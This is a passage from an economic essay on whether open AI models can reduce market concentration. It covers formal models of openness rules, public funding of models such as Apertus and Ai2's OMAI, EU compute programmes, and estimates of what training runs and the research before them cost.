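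The trap occurs in the model, but only in a narrow range. With these numbers, the law lowers welfare only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the model allows. Between 0.192 and 0.257 it raises welfare, sometimes by a large amount. At k = 0.2, where the incumbent would have defended without the law, welfare rises from 56 to 154. Below 0.192, the incumbent is fully open even without the law.

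The trap also disappears easily. In an extension of the model, some of the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model. In the example given, the trap vanishes once experience helps with the rival's model even one-fiftieth as much as it helps with the incumbent's. Most engineers who have spent a year testing and adapting one language model would probably find that experience more useful than that with another. The trap can also vanish when published tools are less useful for adapting the rival's model, or when each unit of use brings extra costs, such as computing, on top of the fee. In one variation, an extra cost of 0.25 per unit, against revenue of 5, turns the loss at k = 0.26 into a gain.

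A further extension of the model, in which the rival has to pay to enter, weakens the case for voluntary openness. The incumbent can restrict openness just enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge the high fee in both periods. With an entry cost of 4 in the example above, reducing openness to 0.42 would deter the rival. A law that ends this kind of exclusion can raise welfare. Here the model comes closest to Widder, West and Whittaker's complaint, since the incumbent looks partly open but keeps others out by withholding the rest.

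### Subsidies and takeovers

A government might instead pay part of the deployer's bill. If the low fee in the example is changed to 0.8 and k is set at 0.185, the incumbent dominates when there is no subsidy, charging 0.8 in period 1 with openness of 0.64. A subsidy of 0.5 per unit leads it to switch to Defend and charge 2.5, so the deployer pays 2.0 even after the subsidy, and openness falls to 0.38. Total use over the two periods drops from 12.0 to 10.2, while the incumbent's profit rises from 9.6 to 11.7.

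This happens because a subsidy leads the deployer to buy more at any given fee. An incumbent earns 2.5 on each extra unit in period 1 if it charges the high fee but only 0.8 if it charges the low fee, so the subsidy leads an incumbent that was nearly indifferent between the two to choose the high fee.

The range is again narrow, from about k = 0.180 to 0.187. Between 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, and all three firms and the users gain, before counting the cost to taxpayers. Elsewhere, the incumbent keeps its strategy and the deployer's bill falls as intended. The sudden jump also depends on allowing only two fees. A real developer can raise its price by any amount, so it would more plausibly absorb part of a subsidy than triple its price.

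Large firms can also buy the deployer or build the application themselves. The merged company charges itself no fee, which encourages use, but in the paper's main version it never switches to the rival's model. With the first set of numbers and no learning, the merger cuts welfare from 154 to 70, because the deployer would have been better off with the rival. With learning at k = 0.26, the merger raises welfare from 159 to 211. The break-even point is about k = 0.18. The losses are smaller if the merged company can still use the rival's model for some of its work.

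### A developer that can refuse

In Xu and colleagues' model the incumbent has to obey the law and can respond only through its price. Qiu and colleagues let the developer break the rule and pay for it. A regulator picks a required level of openness between 0 and 1. A developer below that level pays a penalty, which stands for obligations such as those in the EU's AI Act from which some open-source models are exempt. In different letters from theirs, the penalty at which the developer is indifferent between complying and staying closed is

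p = T × [A₀ + (b − r − v)A]

Here T is the required openness, A₀ is the model's performance at release, and A is its performance after a specialist adapts it. A also equals the revenue. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is b, its gain in reputation from openness is r, and v is the cost of running the model, which openness passes on to the specialist. A₀ appears on its own because Qiu and colleagues assume that better models cost more to document and release.

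If T = 0.5, b = 0.5, r = 0.15 and v = 0.01, the penalty must reach about 0.70 to make the developer of a strong model (A₀ = 1, A = 1.19) open it, and about 0.10 for a weak model (A₀ = 0.1, A = 0.29). A penalty of 0.2 would lead the weak model's developer to open it, while the strong model's developer would pay the penalty and keep its model closed. In the full game, the two sides also bargain over b, which changes these numbers.

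When a developer pays the penalty instead of making its model more open, both it and the specialist end up poorer. When the penalty and the required openness are both very high, the developer withdraws its model. But for weak models, a well-chosen rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off than no rule would. For somewhat stronger models, it moves money from the developer to the specialist and improves the adapted models. So a uniform openness rule would tend to have the least effect on the best models, which mostly belong to the largest firms, unless the penalty rises with performance.

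### What the models leave out

Xu and colleagues assume that the deployer buys access from the developer, leaving out self-hosting and rival hosts. Under Harvest, the incumbent publishes everything and still charges 2.5. But if "everything" includes weights that anyone may run commercially, other hosts can sell the same model for less, as 16 did with DeepSeek-V3. The openness trap is therefore a better argument against forcing closed developers to publish tools and documentation than against requiring them to release weights. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two developers' models are equally capable and that there is only one deployer, who never anticipates lock-in.

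Qiu and colleagues include no rival developer in their analysis, so openness cannot help a competitor in it. They also assume that a fully open developer earns nothing from its model except reputation. Alibaba, which sells hosting for models it has given away, is a counterexample.

Both models start after the incumbent's AI model has been trained and paid for, so neither can show whether an openness rule would discourage a firm from training the next one. That is the main worry when training costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

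### Independent companies that build open models

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, all build their own models, and none of them began as a division of a cloud company. This goes against Azoulay and colleagues' expectation that newcomers would end up mostly in applications. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists DeepSeek as a new entrant alongside incumbents such as Meta, and argues that open models have substantially lowered the barriers to entry. Xu and colleagues cite tests by the firm Artificial Analysis that placed Moonshot's Kimi K3, at its release, near OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, although the strongest closed models still led in some comparisons.

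The llama.cpp data lead to the same conclusion. By March 2026 the program supported 36 model designs from Chinese companies, 20 from academic institutions and 18 from the American technology giants. Some of the Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are also giants, but the figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that only a handful of organisations can produce a usable model.

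Widder, West and Whittaker could answer that these newcomers still need other companies' chips, data centres and distribution, which seems right. Hosting and adapting models have become more open to new firms, and so has building them, to a greater extent than the critics expected, but making chips and the machines that produce them has not. Moonshot could train Kimi K3 itself, but it still needed other companies' machines to serve everyone who wanted to use it.

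## The case for public funding and public computers, and their record

The third answer to whether openness can decentralise AI is that governments can buy computers for newcomers who lack them. Private firms publish models only while it suits them, so on this view anyone who wants a lasting say in what goes into a model needs public money and public computers. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a publicly funded Swiss model, makes this claim about as strongly as any source. It presents open models from public institutions as the alternative to "dependence on a few providers" and says Apertus shows that this is viable at scale.

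### Why the market supplies too few open models

Economists would call an open model a public good. One hospital's use of the weights leaves them just as useful to the next hospital, and once somebody has published them, nobody can stop a third hospital from downloading them. Street lighting and basic research have the same properties. Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of such a good a society should produce. For a project that either happens or doesn't, his condition comes down to

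b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > C

where C is the cost of making the model and bᵢ is what the model is worth to user i, after that user has paid to run it. A private firm acting for itself only asks whether its own bᵢ exceeds C. The argument for public money covers the cases where the sum is large enough but no single firm's benefit is.

Suppose the model costs $30 million. It is worth $2 million to each of 10 large companies, $200,000 to each of 90 public agencies and $80,000 to each of 200 small firms:

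10 × $2m + 90 × $0.2m + 200 × $0.08m = $20m + $18m + $16m = $54 million

Building the model would leave society $24 million better off, but it never gets built. No single user will spend $30 million on something worth at most $2 million to it. The users could share the cost, but each does better by keeping its money and downloading the model the others paid for. Selling access to a closed model also fails, at least if the seller charges everyone the same, because no price brings in $30 million. At $2 million only the large companies buy, and revenue is $20 million. At $200,000 the agencies buy too, and revenue is again $20 million. At $80,000 everybody buys, and revenue is $24 million.

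This argument applies less widely than its supporters sometimes suggest. A seller who could charge each customer the full value would collect $54 million, and AI companies do charge different customers different prices. The argument also fails when one firm has a large enough stake of its own, as Alibaba and NVIDIA do when they give models away to sell cloud services and chips. The case for public money is therefore strongest for what such companies leave out, including training data, recipes and the results of experiments.

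Experiments may be the largest part of the compute needed to develop a model. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) gives an internal estimate that, in some cases, 82% of a training effort is exploratory work and the rest goes into the final model. If ten labs working in secret each need 100 units of compute for similar models, including 82 for experiments, they use 1,000 units in total. If one lab publishes everything and the other nine go straight to the final run, the total is 100 + 9 × 18 = 262. That is a best case, because a lab that wants a different model needs some experiments of its own. The 82% figure is also Ai2's own estimate, which it is using to ask for funding. Even a much smaller saving could still be worthwhile.

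Supporters also cite benefits that no individual customer would pay for. One is national independence. *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), published on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, reports that Europe relies on outside countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Another is support for languages with too few paying speakers to interest a company. The third is auditability, since outsiders can trace a fully open model's behaviour back to its data. Apertus is the best test of all three so far.

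### Training a large model on a shared supercomputer

ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technology institute in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. According to Swisscom, the telecoms company that supported the project, CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU-hours, which also covered research into more specialised models. At the $2.99 an hour used earlier for the insurance company, 10 million GPU-hours would cost about $30 million.

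The machine, Alps, was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers when the first technical report, *Apertus* (2025), described it. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that it has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor. They report that the final training run of the 70-billion-parameter model took about three months and over 6 million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 chips at a time. Using all its chips, Alps could supply that many GPU-hours in a little over three weeks.

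Commercial AI clusters consist of identical machines that do one job, whereas Alps also serves weather forecasters and other scientists. This caused a lot of trouble. In early runs, training slowed whenever other users' jobs made heavy use of the shared disks, so the team had to move the training data to faster flash storage. Some nodes kept crashing because of a bug in Linux. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it, so the engineers patched NVIDIA's driver to avoid it.

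Another fault was in the NVIDIA library that compiles GPU programs when a job starts. It crashed at random, so jobs that used more chips were more likely to fail, and large jobs almost never started. If each of 1,024 nodes had a 0.5% chance of crashing, all of them would start together about 0.6% of the time. The team switched to a newer version of the library and carried on.

The network gave the most persistent problems. Small control messages were travelling in the same queue as everything else and getting stuck behind bulk data. After the engineers and the hardware suppliers traced this, the fix went into libfabric, a free networking library, so other supercomputing centres now have it too. By the end, each chip processed about 723 tokens a second with 4,096 of them running, roughly 80% of what perfect scaling would give. (At that speed 15 trillion tokens take about 5.8 million GPU-hours,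 which fits the reported total.)

The project downloaded websites' current opt-out files in bulk so it could respect refusals of AI training, and internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If they had blocked CSCS, unrelated research on the same network would have lost its outside connections. While the team was developing the next version, a provider did blacklist a shared address after the team's image downloads kept reaching suspicious sites.

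A company would also have run into some of these faults and paid people to fix them, but CSCS published what it learned. Xu, Turki and colleagues report that diagnoses from the first campaign helped them solve two similar problems faster in the second.

### Apertus 1.5 and the verdicts after a year

Version 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. The team continued training the original weights, on 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. The models can now take in images and sound, reason at length before answering, and handle inputs four times as long. The main training runs used about 2 million of the project's 9 million allocated GPU-hours. That is about 22%, close to Ai2's 18%. The rest went on things like post-training, evaluation and tests.

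Nine million GPU-hours is also nearly a tenth of what the GH200 chips in Alps could supply in a year. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), an assessment for the news service Swissinfo, reports that Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges some debate about this share. For about two weeks in the middle of the project, another group of scientists needed the entire machine, and Apertus training had to fit into nights and weekends.

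Assessments of Apertus's performance are mixed. Ibrahim quotes a specialist at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that builds on it, who thinks the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. In the project's own tests of version 1.5, the large model's score for calling outside software tools rose from 58.0 to 70.1, almost matching the 71.6 of Llama 3.3, a Meta model from December 2024. But it made up answers to short factual questions 59.6% of the time, compared with 54.0% for its predecessor. It also cannot yet reason at length and use tools in the same reply, which rules out much of the work people now give to AI agents. The small model does better for its size, and beat every other model in the comparison at following instructions.

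In the release announcement by CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That aim is reasonable, but it gives up a good part of the argument for public provision as a remedy for market concentration, because a model that doesn't compete with private models can't hold down their prices.

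Apertus can still be useful for work that companies have little reason to take on. The canton of Ticino has decided to translate administrative documents with it, and the canton's migration office, which handles personal papers in several languages, gains the most. AI Singapore used Apertus in its SEA-LION project for Southeast Asian languages, partly because it could find out exactly what was in the training data. The Basel news site Bajour runs the model in-house to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Lavrovsky counts at least 70 such deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. These are better evidence of use than the 4 million downloads, since people may download a model and never use it. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for a service that answers citizens' questions but has not used it for clients. Its main complaint is that the answers do not follow the sources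 closely enough.

The language claim holds only in a weaker form. About 40% of the original training data is not in English, compared with an estimated 10% or so for current models in general. In a Polish speech-recognition test, the small Apertus 1.5 had a word error rate of 43.9%, which is still high but well below the 87.1% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and 65.3% for Moonshot's Kimi-Audio. Xu, Turki and colleagues did not test the model's quality in the rarest of its languages, so "more than 1,000 languages" describes its training data better than its ability.

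Apertus 1.5 provides a small example of auditability. Testers noticed that the model sometimes names another company as its maker, especially in less common languages. Because its post-training data came partly from other models, the team searched that data for mentions of other providers but found none. The team now suspects subtler influences from machine-written text. Outsiders can download the data and check for themselves. With an open-weight model like Qwen, they could see the same behaviour but would have to guess at the cause.

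Publishing the weights also does not pay for running them. When Apertus launched, the non-profit project Public AI offered it free outside Switzerland. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) put the capacity for the first month at over 115,000 GPU-hours, worth about $340,000 at $2.99 per GPU-hour. A group of partners led by Amazon Web Services donated it, so the public model reached much of its early audience through the largest cloud company. By September 2026, five outside hosts were serving the large version of Apertus 1.5, and CSCS had announced its own service for Swiss academics.

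### A grant to an American institute

The United States has instead funded an existing non-profit. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, and NVIDIA announced a joint award to Ai2 for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). The NSF is contributing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million over five years. The NSF's reason was that the cost of creating and studying powerful models had outgrown university budgets.

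The first machines, built from NVIDIA's B300 systems, came online in May 2026. By then the project had supported several releases. Molmo 2 is a family of models that understand video, and its 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on important tests. Olmo Hybrid combines two network designs and, in some cases, matched earlier models with about half the training data. Ai2 published new datasets along with the models, the kind of output that supporters of the public-good argument favour.

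Since then the institute has lost many of the people who did this work. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team* reports that at least ten former staff, including the core of the OLMo team, have joined Microsoft. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, said in March that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether donations were best spent on keeping pace with companies that spend billions. Ai2's main backer now funds individual proposals instead of giving it an overall annual budget.

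Ai2 remains productive, but its recent models are small. On 30 November it released Olmicro, five language models of between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters that researchers can use to see how abilities develop during training. A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* described a research agent with 4 billion parameters. The largest OLMo models have 32 billion. In a sign of continued ambition, Ai2 published Olmo-core 3 in October, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only part of the network for each token. For now, the programme mostly gives scientists something to study, which was the purpose of the grant, and does not rival the frontier labs.

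### Who gets time on public machines

Apertus and OLMo are public goods in the economic sense, but supercomputer time is not, because a chip training Apertus cannot model the climate at the same time. Programs that allocate this time therefore need a different justification, and it matters a lot who receives it and whether they have to publish anything.

The European Union buys its supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a joint body with the participating states. One of its machines, JUPITER in Germany, ranked among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026. Around these computers EuroHPC is setting up 19 "AI Factories", which offer start-ups and other small companies free support as well as computing. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* and LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, on the site of the Finnish-based supercomputer, there are three ways in:

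| Route | Size | Waiting time or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small trial amounts | Access within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | Approval within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | Fixed cut-off dates, one year at most |

Small AI companies can use EuroHPC systems for free, while larger firms pay for what they use. Any European organisation, including a large company, can also use a separate open-science route if it makes its results openly available, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

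A Fast Lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours is worth about $150,000. The invented insurance company used 20,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune an open model, less than half of one grant. Training the large Apertus model would have taken about 120 grants. Fast Lane therefore helps start-ups adapt models but does little for anyone who wants to build one. Start-ups can also keep the resulting models closed. Public money then helps a small firm compete, which may be worthwhile, but it doesn't pay for a public good.

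At least for fully open models, the allocations of millions of GPU-hours on public computers have gone to universities and research institutes. The US has a broader scheme for academics, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on machines that federal agencies and companies contribute. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion for it over six years. The NSF started a much smaller pilot a year later, with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners, including NVIDIA and Microsoft. Britain has bought a machine for researchers, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GH200 chips, about half as many as Alps.

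### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's next step is a competition, opened on 30 July 2026, for up to seven much larger sites called "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four planned sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips, and even one of the smaller sites would have seven times as many as the GH200 section of Alps.

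Most of the headline €30 billion will come from consortia of companies, which will build and own the sites. The EU and participating states will promise in advance to buy some of the computing time. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique from a European think tank, the EU's promise can reach 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the states must at least match it. If the equipment costs €4 billion, the EU can promise to buy up to €680 million of time, and the states might add the same. The owners would then have to recover the other €2.64 billion, and the cost of the buildings, from other customers.

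So far the EU has committed only €1 billion for all seven sites, or about €143 million each. Another €4 billion depends on a budget for the years after 2027 that governments have not yet agreed on.

Open Future's main objection is that those other customers can include global cloud companies. The rules let these companies act as anchor customers, especially in the early years, and the services they run on the machines need not meet the sites' conditions on European sovereignty. The think tank points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent much of Europe's new data-centre space, because a contract with one of them helps an operator recover the investment quickly. The EU could therefore help pay for data centres whose biggest tenants are the firms it wants to depend on less. Bidders must present a plan to widen their customer base over time, but they may have little reason to carry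 it out once a cloud company has taken most of the capacity.

Bidding has gone slowly. The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* reports that an informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites. But on 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no formal offers had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. This alone shows little, since consortia often file at the last moment. The next delay is more significant. On 5 November the organisers extended one of the competition's two parts to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Until governments approve those budgets, bidders cannot fully rely on them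 as guaranteed customers.

### Too small and too slow

The most common objection is that these sums are trivial next to what frontier labs spend. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, or $19 million a day, and spending has grown since. The table shows how many days of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending each programme would cover, assuming $2.99 per GPU-hour and $1.15 per euro.

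| Programme | Amount | Days of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus and related Swiss models | 10 million GPU-hours, about $30 million | 1.6 |
| OMAI, all five years | $152 million | 8 |
| Gigafactories, public money with EU funds committed | €2 billion if states match the EU, about $2.3 billion | 120 |
| Gigafactories, whole plan | €30 billion, about $34.5 billion | 1,800 |

Only the full gigafactory plan is on the scale of a frontier lab, but it would divide its capacity among seven sites and many customers over several years.

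Supporters can rightly reply that a public programme does not need to match a lab that also serves hundreds of millions of users, but money does not seem to have been what held Apertus back. Its large model's final run would have cost about $18 million at $2.99 an hour. By Du's figure, DeepSeek spent $5.4 million on the equivalent run for DeepSeek-V3 and got a stronger model nine months earlier. The difference comes partly from the model's design and partly from the Swiss team's refusal to use data that others use freely. Experience probably matters too, since nobody in academia had trained a fully open model of this size before. A larger budget would not fix all of that, though a second and third attempt might.

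The speed objection applies most to new buildings. The EU announced its investment plan in February 2025. If it keeps to the schedule in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), selecting the winners early in 2027 and opening the sites within 18 months, the first sites will start work in the second half of 2028. Programmes that used existing institutions moved faster. OMAI had machines running nine months after the award. The Swiss team began its training campaign on an existing computer early in 2025 and released the model that September. However, version 2.0 of its model is due in 2027, and yearly releases are slow compared with those of frontier labs, which release several models a year.

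### Dependence on NVIDIA, and crowding out

Public computers do not reduce dependence on American chipmakers. Apertus, OMAI and Isambard-AI all run on NVIDIA hardware, and Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the chips in Europe's new sites would also be American. NVIDIA also paid slightly more than half of the OMAI award, part of which was spent on NVIDIA systems. The dependence continues after purchase, since the Swiss engineers had to work around faults in NVIDIA's driver and compiler until the company fixed them.

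Depending on a chip supplier is less confining than depending on a model's owner. NVIDIA could refuse to sell Switzerland the next generation of chips, but it doesn't control what goes into Apertus, and the chips already in Lugano would keep working. This protects a country for some years but doesn't make it permanently independent.

Public spending may also crowd out private effort that would have happened anyway. A free public model might take customers from the small developers it is supposed to help, and public purchases could push up the price of scarce chips. In the formal model discussed earlier, subsidies for users sometimes led the incumbent to raise its price. A rough test for crowding out is whether private companies already supply the same thing. They offer better general open-weight chatbots than public programmes do, but few models that come with full data and recipes or that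 handle Romansh. A programme that sticks to these less common models therefore risks little.

There is little sign that Apertus has displaced any companies. Artificialy builds services on it, Swisscom sells access to it, and the Swiss hosting company Infomaniak wrote part of the software that runs it. The worry about chips is stronger, because hosts were already short of machines in late 2026 and orders for 600,000 more chips would worsen the shortage. In the market for engineers, the pressure has come from private companies, most clearly when Microsoft hired the OLMo team. The code and data those researchers published at Ai2 remain available to everyone, but Ai2 has to rebuild much of the team that would use its new machines.

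## What it costs to build a competitive model and what a follower can skip

The code and data that Ai2's researchers left behind help another developer only if they save it a large expense. Developers spend most of their research money before the final training run, so there may be more to save than it appears from the best-known prices. The $5.4 million that Du gives for DeepSeek-V3, which many firms could raise, covers only that final run.

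### Pricing a training run

Companies rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the speed of the H800, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. They assume utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

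DeepSeek-R1 makes a good example, because it came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives its training compute as about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With 25% utilisation and $2 an hour:

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600 = 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour

4 × 10^24 ÷ 8.9 × 10^17 = 4.5 million GPU-hours

4.5 million × $2 = $9 million

About 2,000 GPUs could do this in three months. A run of 10^26 FLOP has 25 times as many operations, so it takes 112 million GPU-hours, costs $225 million, and requires about 50,000 GPUs to finish in three months. The table also includes Epoch's figure for o1, which Epoch calls a speculative guess.

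| Run | GPU-hours at 25% | Cost at 25%, $2 | Cost at 35%, $1.50 | Cost at 15%, $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 4.5 million | $9 million | $4.8 million | $22 million |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP (guess for o1) | 45 million | $90 million | $48 million | $225 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 112 million | $225 million | $120 million | $562 million |

So the cost could range from about half to two and a half times the middle estimate, even if the operation count is exactly right.

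The cost also depends on whether the chips use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of V3's training, and an H800 using 8-bit numbers has a peak speed of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, the R1-sized run costs $5.9 million, close to Du's figure for V3, the model that R1 started from.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, raises the cost because the model has to write out its own attempts, and chips do this less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu give a chip utilisation of 5–20% for it in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If a fifth of R1's operations ran at 5% utilisation and the rest at 25%, the run would take 8.1 million GPU-hours instead of 4.5 million and cost $16 million.

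The rental price rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were renting so much. At $2.60 an hour, the $9 million run costs nearly $12 million. The two companies probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. Epoch offers this as an illustration, and limits on chip production and finance would probably stop it from going that far. But even a more modest increase would leave smaller developers bidding for a shrinking share of the world's compute.

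### The spending before the final run

Before a final training run, a lab tests ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much this work adds to costs at three companies.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
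| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI's $5 billion is Epoch's estimate, and is part of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on all compute that year. The Chinese figures are firmer because MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could also estimate the number of operations in each final training run and price them with the formula. They compared each year's spending with the models released a quarter later, since a company pays for a model months before releasing it. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training once.

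To get error bars, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, they drew one utilisation and one rental price and applied them to all the models. This is sensible because a high rental price would affect every model a company trained that year. Separate draws for each model would have let the errors cancel out and made the estimates look more precise than they are.

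The error bars are still wide, and MiniMax's depend heavily on one product. Its video generator, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. If Denain and Wu leave out the whole Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is too low, because they could not also remove the Hailuo experiments from the total, but the drop shows that the 22.6% estimate can't support strong conclusions.

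These are also shares of spending rather than of operations. Experiments fail, are held up by other experiments and leave chips idle, so a dollar spent on them produces fewer operations than a dollar spent on final runs. If a company spent 12% of its budget on final runs at 30% utilisation and 88% on experiments at 15%, the final runs would account for 21% of the operations.

The general result still seems solid, because the final run's share of research compute was similar at Ai2 (18% in some cases) and Apertus 1.5 (about 22%). Organisations with very different budgets and aims all spent at least three-quarters of their research compute on other work.

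Research compute at those three companies cost 4.4 to 10.4 times as much as the final runs. At the same ratios, a developer would spend $40 million to $94 million on research compute for a $9 million final run, and $1 billion to $2.3 billion for a $225 million one.

Model developers pay for staff and other expenses as well as compute. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, research compute made up 42% of operating costs at Anthropic in 2025, 45% at MiniMax in the first nine months of that year and 59% at Z.ai in the first six. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in those six months.

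### Old capabilities get cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

A follower gains a good deal by waiting. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

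The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

But these are the costs of running a model, not of training one, so a developer that wants to build a model gains only indirectly when they fall. The closed labs benefit too, as in the science example, where both models came from OpenAI. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) concludes that open models threaten the frontier labs less than it appears, because the labs' own models keep getting cheaper for the same performance. This seems right about costs, but a lab that cuts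 its prices to match an open model still gives up some profit.

The compute needed to train a model to a given standard has also been falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which links many tests to place models from different years on a single scale, estimates a fall of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first took a $225 million training run would cost $37.5 million to reproduce after a year and about $6 million after two, if compute rental prices stayed the same and the follower knew all the improved methods.

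Meanwhile the leaders keep spending more. In 2024, researchers at Epoch estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of 3.5-fold, with training compute growing fivefold and chips improving by 49% a year for the same money. (Fivefold growth divided by 1.49 is about 3.4, so the figures fit together.)

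Total spending on compute, including the cost of serving customers, has grown at a similar pace. OpenAI spent $16 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Final training runs at Anthropic seem not to have grown as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, with less than 10^26 FLOP. He credits fast progress in algorithms and adds that outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of these models. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, so its fivefold trend may not describe 2026 well.

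At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, a final training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $225 million, about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute that quarter. Anthropic uses a mix of chips and presumably pays different prices, but no plausible correction for this would make the final run a large part of its compute spending.

A large training run doesn't guarantee a better model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's published scores. GPT-4.5, which cost $340 million to train by Du's figure, predicted text better after pre-training than o3 did. But o3, which had more reinforcement learning, scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index against 137 for GPT-4.5. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were nearly identical after pre-training and scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, so small differences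 mean little, but the twelve-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is harder to attribute to configuration alone.

The cost of the final run is less of a barrier to smaller developers than most people assumed, since quite a few companies and governments could raise $225 million. But they don't know which run to do, and the leaders learned much of that through years of experiments. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

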